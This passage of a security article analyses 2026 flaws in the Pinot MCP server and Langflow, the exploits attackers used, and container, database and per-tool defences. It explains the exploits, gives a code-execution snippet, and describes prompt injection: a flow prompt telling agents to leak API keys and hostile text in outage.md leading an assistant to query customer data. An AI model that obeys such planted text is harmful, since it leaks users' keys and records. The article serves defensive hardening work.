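StarTree added OAuth in October 2025, two weeks after Akamai first contacted the company, but left it off by default. Akamai lists only versions up to 1.1.0 as affected, while OSV lists everything up to 3.0.1, presumably because of that default. OSV's range is safer to follow.

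As of version 3.1.0, the server listens on 127.0.0.1 by default and accepts HTTP connections on other addresses only if OAuth is on, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-410* (2026). This works well with containers because an operator who wants to publish the port has to change the listening address to 0.0.0.0, and the server then requires OAuth. In the official Python kit, the same change leaves DNS rebinding protection off.

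Permit.io, which sells authorization software, argues in *CVE-2026-49257* that a server should also refuse to start on a network if its login service is unreachable or misconfigured. A failure of the login service can then stop the tool server from restarting, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for a server with access to a production database.

### Langflow's automatic login

Langflow users build an agent by connecting blocks on a screen into a "flow". Blocks can contain Python code, and flows often hold keys for AI services and databases. Langflow can offer its tools over MCP.

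The setting `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN` logs every visitor in as a superuser, Langflow's administrator, without a password. This is convenient on a laptop, but on a machine that others can reach, it gives them control of the whole installation. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (July 2026) explains that the setting was on by default and that any caller could get a superuser token valid for 365 days.

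On the same day, IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) described how an attacker could use that token to run code. Langflow has an endpoint that checks the Python code users write for their own blocks. To check a function, it had Python define the function, and Python evaluates some parts of a function at that moment, before anyone calls it:

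```python
def my_block(x=print("this runs during the check")):
    pass
```

An attacker would replace `print` with code that reads passwords or starts another program. Version 1.10.1 fixed this combination of flaws, CVE-2026-9198. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026) reports that attackers were already exploiting it in August.

IBM published another bulletin on 28 October, covering every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. According to Cornelißen's summary in *Langflow* (2026), CVE-2026-93680 lets a stranger bypass security checks and CVE-2026-110186 lets a stranger run any code on the server. Both have a severity of 9.8. Citing The Hacker News, Cornelißen adds that one flaw involves the listing of MCP tools and the other comes from an incomplete fix to the automatic login. CVE-2026-93680 is probably the MCP flaw, because a public attack program for it lists the MCP tools without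 running code. CVE-2026-110186 would then be the one that comes from the incomplete fix. As of 3 November, Cornelißen knew of no reported attacks using either.

These were not the only ways into Langflow in 2026:

| Disclosed | What a stranger could do | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| March, CVE-2026-33017 | Run code by sending it to the endpoint for public flows | 1.9.0 |
| July, CVE-2026-9198 | Get a superuser token and run code with it | 1.10.1 |
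| August | Act as superuser over MCP, if the operator had turned on a feature called MCP Composer | 1.11.2 |
| October, CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186 | Bypass security checks; run code | 1.13.0 |

The August entry comes from a bulletin by IBM (2026). The March flaw is the best documented, because attackers began using it within 20 hours of the announcement. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) reports that they collected environment variables, configuration files and database credentials, and tried to deliver another program from an outside address.

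Aviral Srivastava, who found the March flaw, pointed out that the mistake was to let callers send their own version of a flow, including its code. The fix was to run only the version stored on the server. A login check wouldn't have been the right fix, because the endpoint runs flows that their owners have made public and so has to be open to everyone.

Turning off Langflow's automatic login is sensible but wasn't always enough. According to Horizon3.ai's *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, automatic login created a superuser account with the same password in every installation. In versions up to 1.10.1, that account could survive after the operator turned the setting off. Tokens are also long-lived, so one issued in June 2026 could still be valid in May 2027. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-9103* therefore recommends invalidating tokens issued while the setting was on.

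### The same five settings against both attacks

The verdicts below are untested inferences from the published details. The Langflow column is for an attacker who can run code without logging in and then behaves like the attackers in March.

| Setting | Pinot: a stranger calls the tools | Langflow: a stranger runs code |
|---|---|---|
| Non-root user | Changes nothing. Pinot checks the server's database account, not its UID. | Limits the attack. The code lacks root's powers but can read everything Langflow can. |
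| Root-owned code | Changes nothing. The attacker doesn't need to change any files. | Limits it slightly. The attacker can't rewrite the program but can change stored flows. |
| Minimal image | Changes nothing. The attacker doesn't start any programs. | Limits it slightly. Some ready-made scripts fail, but Python has to stay. |
| Closed port | Prevents it, for strangers on the network. | Prevents it, for strangers on the network. |
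| Restricted outbound traffic | Changes nothing. The server has to reach Pinot, and the rows leave in the reply to the stranger's request. | Limits it. Downloads from unapproved addresses fail, but the attacker may still get the keys. |

Restricting access to the port is the only setting that prevents either attack, but its protection is incomplete. According to IBM's July bulletin on the superuser token, Langflow's CORS defaults could let any website obtain that token through a visitor's browser. Publishing the port only to 127.0.0.1 would not reliably have stopped this. A team that shares one Langflow installation also can't close the port completely. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports advice from the security company Sysdig not to expose Langflow directly to the internet. Teams usually follow this advice by using a VPN, or a proxy that checks each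 user's login first.

Root-owned code protects Langflow less than it protects the project server, because Langflow stores its flows, including the code in their blocks, in a database it must be able to write to. An attacker can probably leave code in somebody's flow and wait for Langflow to run it. Starting a fresh container from a clean image wouldn't remove that code, so after a break-in the operator should also review the stored flows.

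**Outbound restrictions** would probably have blocked the further program in the March attacks, since no operator would have approved the attackers' address. They protect keys less well, because code inside the process may be able to put a key into the server's reply, which travels back over the connection the attacker opened. An attacker who has the key to an AI service can use it from their own computer, where the container's rules don't apply.

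The severity scores partly reflect the difference between the two cases. CVE-2026-49257 in Pinot scores 10.0 and CVE-2026-9198 in Langflow scores 9.8. The ratings differ only in scope, which records whether the harm extends beyond the vulnerable program. In Pinot it does, because the database is a separate system. But Langflow attackers in March also got credentials for connected databases, so the extra 0.2 points are a poor reason to patch Pinot first.

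### Database accounts, tokens and permissions for each tool

Even a perfectly confined project server holds its database password. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation* warns that code execution in Langflow can expose the data and secrets available to the server's process. The permissions set in the database and the other services behind the server determine what those secrets can be used to do.

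**A narrow database account** helps in both cases. Suppose the company's database is PostgreSQL and the agent only needs to know which customers are in which region. An administrator could set up the account like this:

```sql
CREATE VIEW customer_regions AS
  SELECT name, region FROM customers;

CREATE ROLE project_server LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON customer_regions TO project_server;
```

A view is a stored query that other queries can use like a table. With PostgreSQL's default settings, this account can read the view without any rights to the `customers` table. The administrator sets the password separately and makes sure the account doesn't inherit wider rights. A stranger who calls `query_database` can then get names and regions but no email addresses or payment details, and can't delete anything. The same limits apply to an attacker who steals the password and connects from another machine.

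Database permissions are also more reliable than checking the text of a query. The Pinot server checked the first word of the query, and the Doris server checked the first part. The database checks permissions for every statement it runs, so it would also refuse a forbidden statement hidden behind a semicolon.

**Short-lived tokens** help only against theft. If the project server used a database token that expired after 15 minutes, an attacker who copied it would soon need another one. An attacker who still controls the process can take each new token as it arrives. Short-lived tokens wouldn't have helped Pinot's users, because the strangers never needed to see the token, and the server would have kept renewing it and using it for them.

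**Permissions for each tool** limit what a caller can ask for. Someone who only queries Pinot doesn't need the tools that create schemas, so the server can refuse calls to those tools or leave them out. Callers must log in first, because the server has to identify them before it can give them different rights.

Such a check is part of the server's code, so an attacker who runs code in the process can skip it. If some users need to change data, running two servers in separate containers is safer, one with a read-only database account and the other with write access.

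The server can better solve the confused deputy problem by exchanging each caller's login for a database token that belongs to that person. The database then applies the caller's rights instead of the server's. This takes more work, and every user has to be set up in the database, so many small projects will settle for a single account with narrow permissions.

Akamai recommends that servers, at a minimum, require authentication, check every argument and have as few rights as possible on the systems behind them. Limiting rights is hard in Langflow because users keep adding flows that need new credentials. Giving each team its own installation would limit how many keys one break-in exposes. Each flow can also have its own key, with a spending limit if the AI service offers one. Separate keys are easier to replace after a break-in, and Cornelißen advises replacing the keys of any installation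 that was open to the internet.

### Harmful calls that the server allows

An attacker can also misuse a server through calls it is meant to accept. Attackers did something close to this in June 2026 with another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-55255. A logged-in user could run anyone's flow by sending its ID, because Langflow didn't check who owned it. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that an attacker ran other people's flows with a prompt telling the flows to leak API keys.

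Sysdig found that, on a single private installation, CVE-2026-55255 was less useful to an attacker than the code execution flaw from March. But on a service that runs each customer's flows in a separate sandbox, the March flaw alone leaves an attacker confined to one sandbox. With CVE-2026-55255, Langflow itself started the victim's flow using the victim's credentials, so the sandboxes could work as intended and still not protect the victim.

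Hostile text, such as a request for the customer table planted in `outage.md`, doesn't even need an account, because the developer's own assistant makes the call. The narrow account limits the result to names and regions. The developer can reduce it further by replacing `query_database` with a tool that answers one question:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def customers_in_region(region: str) -> list[str]:
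    """Names of the customers in one region."""
    rows = db.execute(
        "SELECT name FROM customer_regions WHERE region = %s",
        (region,),
    )
    return [row[0] for row in rows]
```

The database driver treats `region` as a value and never as part of the SQL, so a semicolon in it has no effect. The agent can no longer write its own queries, although hostile text could still lead it to call the tool once for every region. Limiting the number of calls would slow this down, and logging them would make it visible. This approach is less flexible, because the developer has to write another tool whenever someone has a new kind of question.

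If an agent serves one customer at a time, the database can restrict the agent's account to that customer's rows. This restriction should depend on the account rather than on a setting that the server changes for each session. If the agent can send any SQL, hostile text could lead it to change that setting and read another customer's rows.

These limits apply equally to a query the developer wanted and one prompted by a hostile document, if both read the same rows. For calls that send data out or change it, the remaining protection is to have a person who can see the full arguments approve them, which works better if such calls are rare.

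Sometimes a permitted request leads to code execution. Another flaw in IBM's October bulletin, CVE-2026-110193, let a user with few rights get Langflow's built-in assistant to write a block containing operating system commands and submit it. Once those commands run, the container's settings can again limit what the attacker does.
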